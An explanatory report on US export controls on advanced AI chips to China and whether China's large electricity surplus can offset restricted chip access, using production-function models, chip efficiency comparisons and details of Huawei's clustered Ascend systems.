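# Can Abundant Electricity Make Up for Restricted Access to AI Chips?

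## The chip controls, the electricity gap and the dispute over them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These chips train and run systems such as ChatGPT. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding power stations far faster. AI data centres need very large amounts of both chips and electricity. Companies, officials and analysts disagree about how much the controls can achieve. Some expect China's electricity to make up for the chips it cannot buy, while others think extra electricity is of little use without chips to consume it.

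### What an AI chip does, and what it draws

An AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called parameters. To answer a question, a computer turns the words into numbers and multiplies them by the parameters, layer after layer. To train the model, the computer does the same calculations on an enormous body of text or images, measures the error in each output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. An AI chip, or accelerator, has thousands of small circuits that do these calculations at the same time. Examples include the B300 from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and the Ascend 950 from Huawei, its main Chinese rival.

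A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, and a chip's speed in FLOP/s is how many it does each second. "Compute" means computing capacity for AI, measured in operations per second for a stock of chips and in total operations for a training run. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, peaks at about 989 trillion FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Analysts add up the compute of different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one H100.

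No real workload keeps a chip at its peak speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. The share of peak speed it reaches is called its utilisation, and 40% is respectable for a large training run. At that utilisation, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that the largest runs passed in 2025, while 100,000 H100s would need 29 days.

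Operators also need many chips because each one has limited memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so it takes 25 chips just to store one copy of the model. These chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Only a few companies make HBM well, and export controls now target it separately from the processors.

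The electricity needed depends on the number of chips and how much power each draws. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Dividing that by its speed gives its energy efficiency, about 0.7 watts per TFLOP/s (a trillion FLOP per second), or equivalently 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule. The rest of the system also draws power. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1,275 watts per chip, and the network and optics between servers add more. The draw of the whole system is called its all-in power, and comparisons between chips can change a good deal depending on whether an analyst uses this figure or the chip's draw alone.

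The data centre building also uses electricity, mostly for cooling and through losses in the wiring. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the amount its computing equipment uses. With a PUE of 1.2, each H100 in the example accounts for about 1,530 watts. The 100,000 chips therefore need about 150 megawatts, and their month of training uses a little over 100 gigawatt-hours, roughly what 10,000 American homes use in a year.

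Answering a query with a finished model takes far less electricity than training it, but the answers add up across a very large number of users. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* reports that American data centres' electricity use stayed roughly flat from 2005 to 2016, because efficiency gains offset the growing number of sites. It then more than doubled by 2023 as Amazon, Google and Facebook moved to the power-hungry hardware that machine learning needs.

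### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence to export chips that exceeded both a threshold for calculation speed and a threshold for the speed of links to other chips. The H100 and its predecessor, the A100, exceeded both, and the Bureau would refuse licences for China by default. The rule also covered the machines and parts that Chinese factories need to make advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans from helping those factories without permission.

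Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had much the same processors but slower links. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau ended this workaround by replacing the link-speed test with one based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100's TPP is 989 times 16, or about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. A second test, of performance per unit of chip area, stopped designers from using smaller chips to stay below the limit. The Bureau also tightened the rules on chipmaking machines. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. With a TPP of about 2,400 but plenty of fast memory, it was weak for training but rather good for running models.

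In December 2024 the Bureau restricted sales of HBM to China, including HBM that South Korean companies make with American technology. The restriction covered separate stacks, which a Chinese chipmaker would buy for its own processors, but not the HBM inside finished chips that the rules still allowed, such as the H20.

Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide tiered licensing system, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In April 2025 Washington told Nvidia that even the H20 needed a licence. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. An analysis on JD Supra recounts that on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that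 Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip, for a 25% fee.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. The Bureau now reviews applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It still presumes refusal for more powerful chips. The rule sets strict conditions. Sales of any one product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, the exporter must show that the sales will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. The easier treatment covers only exports from the United States, so chips that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes for Nvidia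 must enter the United States before going to China, and the government collects its 25% as an import tariff when they do.

Nvidia shipped few H200s to China at first. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, described the exports so far as a "very small quantity". Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but Beijing was now the obstacle. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November some 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November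 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products to China in the previous quarter and had now stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason and did not rule out resuming shipments.

Throughout this period, a Chinese company that could not import chips could still rent them from a data centre in a third country and use them over the internet. American law allowed this. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, traces the position to a 2009 opinion, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules.

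The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that opening on 19 November 2026. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know that it will supply "significant" compute to a company whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or H200s, so the rule still allows small-scale renting but covers anything near the size of the training run described above. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the count includes all "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share work as a unified whole, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one large cluster into several small ones on paper.

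Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Bureau will judge applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick videos or products for users, because it says they pose no comparable security threat. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt from this requirement if they report their shipments. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

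Congress may tighten China's access to chips again. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three measures on chips. The House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*.

### The electricity gap

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was about a third of the world's output and 2.4 times the American total (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Averaged over the year, China's output was about 1,200 gigawatts, compared with roughly 500 in the United States. The gap is also growing. In 2025 China added more than three times France's total generating capacity, and its plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for another 1,500 gigawatts of capacity, more than the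 whole European Union has installed.

Those 1,500 gigawatts are nameplate capacity, the most the plants could produce under ideal conditions. Two-thirds of the growth is to come from renewable sources, and a solar farm produces nothing at night. A data centre that runs around the clock depends on the grid's firm capacity, the smaller amount it can rely on when demand peaks.

Either country generates enough electricity to run hundreds of clusters like the 150-megawatt one in the example. The two sides disagree about how quickly each country can bring new power to sites with chips ready to run and, in China's case, whether there will be enough chips to use that power.

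### Who holds what

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warns of an "electron gap" with China and has told Washington that America's ability to build new energy capacity is "trapped in a regulatory chokehold". This argument is about the United States, where companies will own chips they cannot switch on if the grid cannot keep up. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also asked Congress in 2025 for energy "in all forms". Yew and Wen report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own very large data centres, calls electricity the key constraint on AI. He predicts that China will eventually "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its lead in generation.

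In November 2025, Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, citing its cheaper energy and lighter regulation. He softened the remark the same day. OpenAI and Nvidia both stood to gain from being believed. OpenAI wants faster permits for power plants, and Nvidia was losing sales to the export controls, which Huang had lobbied to loosen.

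In China the argument has been more about making do with weaker chips. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering them could match the results of the most advanced ones. He also praised China's power generation and grid as a foundation for AI. Less efficient chips need more power for the same compute, but an operator with spare electricity can install more of them. Brookings observed in 2025 that Chinese officials did not yet link energy to AI as openly as US officials did, although a state programme, "Eastern Data, Western Computing", was already building data centres with targets for clean power.

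Analysts on the other side think chips will decide the matter. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defends the group's scenario in which China trails by three to six months through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. It describes the need for energy as "downstream" of the need for chips, because a data centre draws power only for the chips it has. The group expects the United States to find enough power to avoid a bottleneck in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers critical. It also favours much stricter enforcement of the controls.

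Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of compute, also sees chips as China's main shortage and thinks money can largely solve America's power problem. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, argues that Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's and that Huawei cannot make nearly enough of them to compensate.

The two camps disagree about what economists call the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits total output, so that adding more of any other input does not increase it. OpenAI and Musk think this input is, or soon will be, electricity, while McGuire and the AI Futures Project think it is chips. The camps also differ, usually without saying so, over the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is zero, surplus electricity does not help a country that is short of chips.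 The higher it is, the more China can use electricity to make up for the chips it lacks.

A third position is that the answer depends on the date. While China is short of chips, its spare power is of little use. Once its factories can make chips in large numbers, it could plug them in at once, while American companies waited for grid connections. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this, agreeing that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI come in the 2030s rather than in 2027 or 2028. It thinks China could make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its controls as loosely as it has. It also thinks strict enforcement, extended to key equipment and components, could delay Chinese independence in chips until the late 2030s.

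## When extra power can replace missing chips, and when it cannot

The dispute over the binding constraint fits into a short formula. The compute that a country or a company can actually use is:

usable compute = u × c × min(N, P/w)

N is the number of AI chips on hand, c is the peak speed of each one, and P is the electrical power available to run them. The all-in power of one chip is w, so P/w is the number of chips that the power supply can run. The min() takes the smaller of its two entries because computing requires both chips and power. Utilisation is u, which was 40% in the earlier training example.

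P covers only the computing equipment, so a site that draws 1.2 gigawatts (GW) from the grid with a PUE of 1.2 has a P of 1 GW. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 150 megawatts for about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That gives a w of roughly 1,800 watts per chip, although Meta planned to limit the chip itself to 960 watts.

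The cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier needs about 128 megawatts at 1,275 watts per chip, before cooling. If its owner could get only 90 megawatts, about 70,600 chips could run, and the 29-day training run would take 41 days even if the owner bought more chips.

If P divided by N is more than w, there is power to spare and chips are the limit. If it is less, power is the limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on the energy used in running AI models, applies the same test to the output of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. It adds that the answer can depend on whether the calculation uses a chip's theoretical peak speed or the speed it reaches in service. The same H100s can appear short of power at their peak speed but short of compute at their actual speed, which is lower because of time spent waiting for data and other losses.

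### Two states with different chips

Suppose state A has 1 million chips of speed 1. Export controls keep state B from buying these chips, and it has 1 million chips of speed 0.4. Every chip draws 1 kilowatt, and both states reach the same utilisation, u, so it does not affect the comparison. (Huawei's real systems differ from Nvidia's in power draw as well as speed.) Each state needs 1 GW to run all its chips.

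| Situation | A's compute | B's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Both have ample power | 1.0 million | 0.4 million |
| A can power only 0.3 GW of chips | 0.3 million | 0.4 million |
| B makes 2.5 million chips and powers them with 2.5 GW | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |

When both sides have ample power, B has 40% of A's compute. With ten times as much electricity, B would still have 0.4 million units, because all its chips are already running.

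If A can find only 0.3 GW, it can run just 300,000 of its chips and falls behind B. B has gained nothing, and its spare power only keeps its own chips on. The shortage must also be severe, because A stays ahead as long as it can power more than 40% of its chips.

B can also catch up by making 2.5 million of its weak chips. It then uses 2.5 kilowatts for each unit of compute where A uses 1, which it can supply because electricity is abundant. The extra electricity makes up for the poor quality of B's chips but not for a shortage of them, since B had to make another 1.5 million before it could use the extra power. If the larger cluster's utilisation were only four-fifths of A's, B would need about 3.1 million chips and 3.1 GW.

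Extra electricity can offset chip restrictions only if the restricted state can make many more weak chips or its rival is short of electricity.

### What each side can do about its shortage

When chips are the limit, the formula reduces to u × c × N. It no longer includes the power each chip draws, so B loses no compute by using inefficient chips while it has electricity to spare. B can also keep running old chips that an owner short of power would retire. When power is the limit, the formula becomes u × P × c/w, so compute depends on the chips' energy efficiency, c/w, rather than their number.

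Unlike B, A can buy more efficient chips to get more computing from the same power. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that a 150-megawatt site filled with GB200s does 1.9 times the work of the same site filled with H100s, with fewer chips. A similar upgrade would take A from 0.3 million units to about 0.57 million on the same 0.3 GW and put it back ahead of B, but A would have to buy a new set of chips.

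A can also slow its chips down instead of switching most of them off. Ardestani and colleagues planned Meta's site this way, using a version of the min() formula in which the operator chooses each chip's power limit. They projected that cutting a GB200 from 1,200 watts to 1,000 would slow it by only 5%, and that cutting it to 900 would slow it by 12%. A lower limit lets more chips share the same supply, so the site does more work overall. They settled on 960 watts and expected the site to do about 11% more work than at 1,200. If A achieved the same gain, its 0.3 GW would yield about 0.33 million units, still less than B's 0.4 million.

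Better software helps both states. *Position* reports that storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the energy per token from about 3.5 joules to 1.2, for a model of about 65 billion parameters running on H100s. The measurements it collects come from different set-ups, so the ratio is rough. Techniques that reduce both the calculation and the energy needed for each token raise output whether chips or power are scarce. They narrow the gap between the two states only if B finds them and A does not.

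The formula also shows that some claims in the public dispute are compatible, because power can be the limit for Meta while chips are the limit for China. The Meta engineers write that power has overtaken chips as the main bottleneck in AI. In *The Rise of “Watt’s Law” and Why Power Could Put a Ceiling*, Maryam Cope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, likewise argues that power supply, "not silicon", limits how fast new compute can come into use. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) holds that China's deficit in the number and quality of its chips would remain "even with unlimited power capacity". Meta can buy Nvidia's best chips and China can't, and China's surplus electricity doesn't help it so long as chips are its limit.

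The disagreement is over how much power A can add and how many chips B can make. Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay American data centres by months, not years, which would leave A well above the point where B overtakes it. Cope expects countries under export controls to train models on larger clusters of weaker chips, which would turn the controls from "hard stops" into "cost taxes". This matches the case in which B makes 2.5 million chips, which depends on B's factories at least as much as on its power stations.

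A data centre needs more than chips and power, and min() can also include memory and networks. A teaching calculator from Stanford compares the annual growth of four inputs (45% for chip production, 35% for networks, 28% for memory bandwidth and 15% for energy) and identifies the slowest, energy, as the current bottleneck. The calculator is labelled a toy, and its method has a flaw that also appears in arguments about China. Growth rates show which input will eventually run short if nothing changes, but which one is short today depends on how much of each there is. China's generating capacity is growing very fast, but this adds no compute in any year when its chips already have all the power they can use.

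### Why more power does not speed up a finished chip

B might try to use its spare electricity to run its existing chips faster. A chip's speed depends on its clock frequency, the number of steps its circuits take each second. At each step, the circuits charge and discharge tiny stores of electricity, which takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage. The power used for this switching is therefore proportional to V² × f, where V is the voltage and f is the frequency.

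Circuits also need a higher voltage to switch reliably at a higher frequency. *GreenLLM* (2025), a paper on saving energy when running language models, treats voltage as roughly proportional to frequency, which makes power proportional to the cube of frequency. Doubling a chip's power would then raise its speed by the cube root of two, or about 26%, taking B from 0.4 million units to about 0.5 million. To match A without making more chips, B would have to run each one 2.5 times as fast, at nearly 16 times the power.

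Real chips follow the cube law only loosely. In *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026) measured four Nvidia GPU models, from the A40 to the H200, on molecular simulations and a stress test. The chips drew a baseline amount of power at any frequency, and their voltage could not fall below a fixed minimum. Power rose linearly with frequency up to a certain point, then with the square of the frequency beyond that point. The chips did the most work per joule near this turning point, which for the stress test was about 1,000 megahertz, well below the maximum frequency of all four.

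More power therefore helps if a chip has been running below its limit. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, capped the power of H100s and H200s at levels from 200 to 700 watts and had them multiply large tables of numbers. Between 500 and 700 watts, each additional 100 watts raised speed by about 10%. Over that range, 40% more power brought about 21% more speed, compared with the 12% that the cube law predicts. But the H100 accepts a limit of at most 700 watts, and its top clock speed is 1,980 megahertz, so an owner already running it at full power cannot give it more. Such limits exist partly because nearly all the power that goes into a chip comes out as heat. The GB200, at up to 1,200 watts, already needs liquid cooling.

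For some work, extra power doesn't help even within the permitted range. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) tested Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips on a reasoning task for a single user. They produced about 48 tokens per second whether capped at 400 watts or 600, because the processor was waiting for data from memory. At 300 watts the rate fell to about a third, so there is also a limit to how far an operator can lower the cap to save power.

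In Meta's projections for training (Ardestani and colleagues), a GB200 limited to 960 watts runs 2.4 times as fast as an H100, and one limited to 1,200 watts runs 2.5 times as fast. A state with unlimited electricity could choose the higher limit and get about 4% more compute from each chip for 25% more power.

### Fixed proportions in the short run, substitution in the long run

Economists call a formula like min(N, P/w) a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. It describes inputs that work only in fixed proportions, so their elasticity of substitution is zero.

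A more general formula lets the elasticity take other values. Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces it to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution. For chips K and power E it reads:

Y = [(1 − γ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + γ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, σ is the elasticity of substitution and γ is the weight of power. If K and E both start at 1, then Y does too, and γ is power's share of the combined cost. As σ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Leontief function. When σ is 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^(1−γ) × E^γ. When σ is infinite, the inputs are perfect substitutes and add up.

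Epoch AI estimates that the chips in a leading data centre cost about ten times as much as its power, so 0.1 is a reasonable value for γ. The table shows how output changes at that weight if power grows and the number of chips stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Output with twice the power | Output with unlimited power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
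| 1 | 1.07 | no ceiling |
| Infinite | 1.10 | no ceiling |

B needs 2.5 times its original output to match A. At any elasticity below 1, there is a limit to how far extra electricity can raise output, and at 0.5 that limit is only 11% above the starting point. At an elasticity of 1, B could in principle match A, but it would need about 9,500 times as much power.

For chips already in place, the elasticity is close to zero, as the measurements of clock speed suggest. It can be higher over a longer period, because engineers can redesign the next chip and companies can build more factories. *Position* likewise presents its own formula as a short-run approximation.

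Economists have studied the same contrast in ordinary machinery. In a putty-clay model, a firm can choose how much energy a machine will need while the design is still soft like putty, but once the machine is built, that choice is fixed like hardened clay. Kehoe and Atkeson (1997) used this model in *Models of Energy Use* to explain why a country's energy use barely responds to prices from year to year, although energy use differs widely between countries where prices have long differed. They also calculated that a tax that doubles the price of energy would eventually reduce output by 5.3% in the putty-clay model, compared with 33% in a model where capital and energy remain tightly linked even in the long run.

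Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and all other inputs using American data from 1949 to 2009. Energy's share of the economy's costs rose and fell almost in step with its price, so firms could do little to avoid paying more. That pattern fits a year-to-year elasticity between 0 and about 0.05, and they used 0.02 as an illustration. They note that models with five- or ten-year time steps use 0.4 or 0.5.

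The difference comes from new technology, which takes time to develop. By one estimate, the American economy's efficiency in using fossil energy improved by only 0.1% a year before the 1973 oil shock and by about 2.5% a year afterwards. Even at the faster rate, halving the energy needed for the same output takes about 28 years.

These numbers describe a whole economy short of fuel, so they are only a rough guide to how quickly China could adapt to a shortage of chips. AI hardware changes much faster than power stations or car fleets, though the American firms of the 1970s were free to buy any machine that would save oil. The main way China could raise the elasticity is to make weak chips in far larger numbers, but the United States also restricts the machines and high-bandwidth memory this would take.

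## How weaker chips are combined, and how much more power they draw

Huawei is trying to make up for weak chips by using more of them, as state B did in the earlier example, and wires hundreds or thousands into one machine. In that example, every chip drew the same power and both states had the same utilisation, but real Chinese systems use more energy per operation than Nvidia's and usually have lower utilisation in training.

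### Why chips from an older process do less per joule

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing, or process, after a length in nanometres (7 nm, 5 nm, 3 nm), although the names no longer match the size of any part of the chip. A newer process prints smaller transistors, the switches that make up the circuits, and places them closer together. Smaller transistors and shorter wires store less charge, so each switching step takes less energy. The transistors can often run at a slightly lower voltage too, which saves more energy.

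Transistor density also affects energy use indirectly. Epoch AI reports that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes chips for Huawei, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on its best mass-production process, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. A designer with half the density must either build a larger chip, which is more likely to contain a defect, or build fewer arithmetic circuits and run them at a higher frequency, which takes more energy per operation. Export controls keep SMIC from closing the gap by buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Epoch AI expects the gap to last until 2030.

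Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list the speed and rated power of the main chips. Dividing one by the other gives their efficiency on 16-bit numbers:

| Chip | Released | Process class | Peak TFLOP/s | Rated watts | TFLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 2022 | 7 nm | 376 | 400 | 0.94 |
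| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm | 989 | 700 | 1.41 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 7 nm | 752 | 700 | 1.07 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 5 nm | 2,250 | 1,000 | 2.25 |

The B200 does about 2.1 times as much work per joule as the 910C. The difference in manufacturing process explains only part of this gap. The B200 is 60% more efficient than the H100, although TSMC makes both on closely related processes, and the 910C is more efficient than the A100, although both are 7 nm chips. Huawei can therefore gain some efficiency from better design, but Nvidia is also improving its designs and has access to a better manufacturing process.

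### Inside the CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, released in 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the Chinese company SiliconFlow, describes how it works. Each server holds eight AI chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips, which route data between chips. Twelve racks hold the 48 servers, and four more hold only switch chips, 112 in all, each linked directly to every server. All 384 AI chips can therefore send data at full speed at the same time, an arrangement called non-blocking. A link between two servers is less than 3% slower than a link inside one, and adds less than a microsecond of delay.

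A group of chips with links this fast is a scale-up domain, and software can treat it almost as one large chip. Nvidia's equivalent, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 chips in a single rack. Copper cables can connect chips over that short distance, and they need very little power. Huawei's racks are too far apart for copper at these speeds, so it uses optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) counts 6,912 of them, or 18 for every chip. Nvidia announced a comparable optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because it was too expensive and unreliable and used too much power.

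Patel and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models chips and data centres. The usual power figures for CloudMatrix are the firm's estimates, not measurements by Huawei. In the table, 1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| All-in power (kilowatts) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
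| Watts per TFLOP/s | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| All-in watts per chip | 1,460 | 2,010 | 0.7 |

In the text of their article, Patel and colleagues put the gap slightly higher, at 4.1 times the power and 2.5 times the power per operation. The Nvidia figure is plausible, since Meta allowed roughly 1,800 watts for each GB200 at a site where it planned to run the chips below their maximum.

Counting its share of the system's other equipment, each Ascend 910C draws less power than a GB200 but does less than a third of the work. The 910Cs account for about 270 of the system's 559 kilowatts, or 48%, if they run at their rated 700 watts. The rest goes to ordinary processors, switches, optics and other equipment. In Nvidia's rack, the AI chips take about 60% of the total. Huawei's chips are therefore less efficient, and they also need more equipment around them for each unit of compute.

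Matching the peak speed of the 100,000 H100s in the earlier training example would take about 127,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 330 CloudMatrix systems, which would draw about 185 megawatts before cooling. The H100s need 128 megawatts, not counting the network between servers, and 40,000 GB200s would need about 80.

Patel and colleagues think the extra power matters little in China because they consider electricity plentiful there and chips the constraint. On that view, Huawei made a sensible trade by using more power for optics to build a larger domain.

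### What Huawei's own tests measure

A language model answers a query in two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the chips' arithmetic circuits busy. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must read the model's parameters and the stored record of the conversation from memory, so decode speed usually depends on memory bandwidth.

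Zuo and colleagues tested both stages on CloudMatrix with DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each chip processed 6,688 tokens per second in prefill and 1,943 in decode, while each user waited less than 50 milliseconds per token. When they cut the wait to under 15 milliseconds, decode fell to 538 tokens per second, because the chips could serve fewer users at once. DeepSeek's own service averaged about 1,850 tokens per second in decode on each Nvidia H800.

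The paper measures efficiency in tokens per second per TFLOP/s of peak speed. CloudMatrix scored 1.29 in decode, better than published results for the H100 and H800. This metric reflects how well software uses a chip's arithmetic capacity and doesn't account for how much electricity the chip needs.

At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1,460 watts per chip, CloudMatrix used roughly 0.75 joules per token in decode. An H800 used about 0.69, assuming it draws 1,275 watts, the same as an H100 with its share of the server. The comparison favours Huawei because its figure comes from a controlled test, while the H800's is an average over live traffic. Even so, Huawei's energy penalty in decode looks small against Nvidia's previous generation. Patel and colleagues estimate that CloudMatrix needs 1.9 times as much power as the GB200 for the same memory bandwidth and 1.2 times as much for the same memory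 capacity. Both penalties are smaller than the one for the same amount of arithmetic.

### The systems of 2026

Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR has slower memory (1.6 terabytes per second) and suits prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory (4 terabytes per second) and suits decode. Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the design because HBM was scarce, using cheaper memory where speed mattered least. On 4-bit numbers, the smallest format in common use, the 950 peaks at 2 PFLOP/s, compared with 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. On 8-bit numbers, it is about half as fast as an H100.

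The energy gap has probably widened too. Huawei sells a slightly cut-down 950PR on a card with a power limit of 600 watts and a peak speed of 1.56 PFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers, or 0.38 watts per TFLOP/s. The B300 draws 0.09 watts per TFLOP/s, based on the 1,200 watts that Blablová and Rahman list. The Huawei card therefore draws about four times as much power for the same speed, or about three times as much on 16-bit numbers, whereas the 910C draws 2.1 times as much as the B200. These are ratings rather than measurements, and the card may draw less than its limit in practice.

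Huawei again plans to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. In September 2025, it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips, and the Atlas 960 SuperPoD, with 15,488. The Atlas 950 would fill 160 cabinets and reach 16 EFLOP/s (an EFLOP/s is 1,000 PFLOP/s) on 4-bit numbers. Peddie notes in *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* that five racks of Nvidia's Rubin generation would reach 18 EFLOP/s.

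| System | Chips in one domain | Link speed per chip, one way | All chips at full speed at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |

The link speeds come from Epoch AI. Deployment has started with smaller systems. *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* (Jin, 2026) reports that the Atlas 950 Huawei showed in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips. That is one of the eight blocks in the full design. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that by September Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 systems with the older 910C, and that systems with the Ascend 950 had entered commercial use. A thousand full-size CloudMatrix systems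 would draw about 560 megawatts, less than 0.05% of China's average electricity output. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports that the first cluster with the 950DT began operating in November, for customers abroad.

In September 2026 Huawei also presented a system with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips and a peak speed of 8 EFLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. It matches the peak speed of the 8,192-chip design with half as many chips, and is far smaller than the 15,488-chip version from a year earlier. Huawei plans to release the first version of the chip early in 2027.

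Huawei says it can join more than a million processors in a SuperCluster, which links many SuperPoDs through a slower outer network. A million chips at CloudMatrix's 1,460 watts each would draw about 1.5 gigawatts. They would be two-thirds of the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

The largest Chinese cluster with published details is the Sugon 8000, which another company, Sugon (also known as Dawning), showed in Shanghai in July. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the country's first domestically produced AI supercluster with 100,000 cards. Li (2026), in *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals*, visited the working installation in Zhengzhou for the state-run *Global Times*. It fills a hall of only about 2,000 square metres, and its chips sit in a liquid that boils and carries off their heat. Li reports that it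 could meet 5 to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it were used for nothing else.

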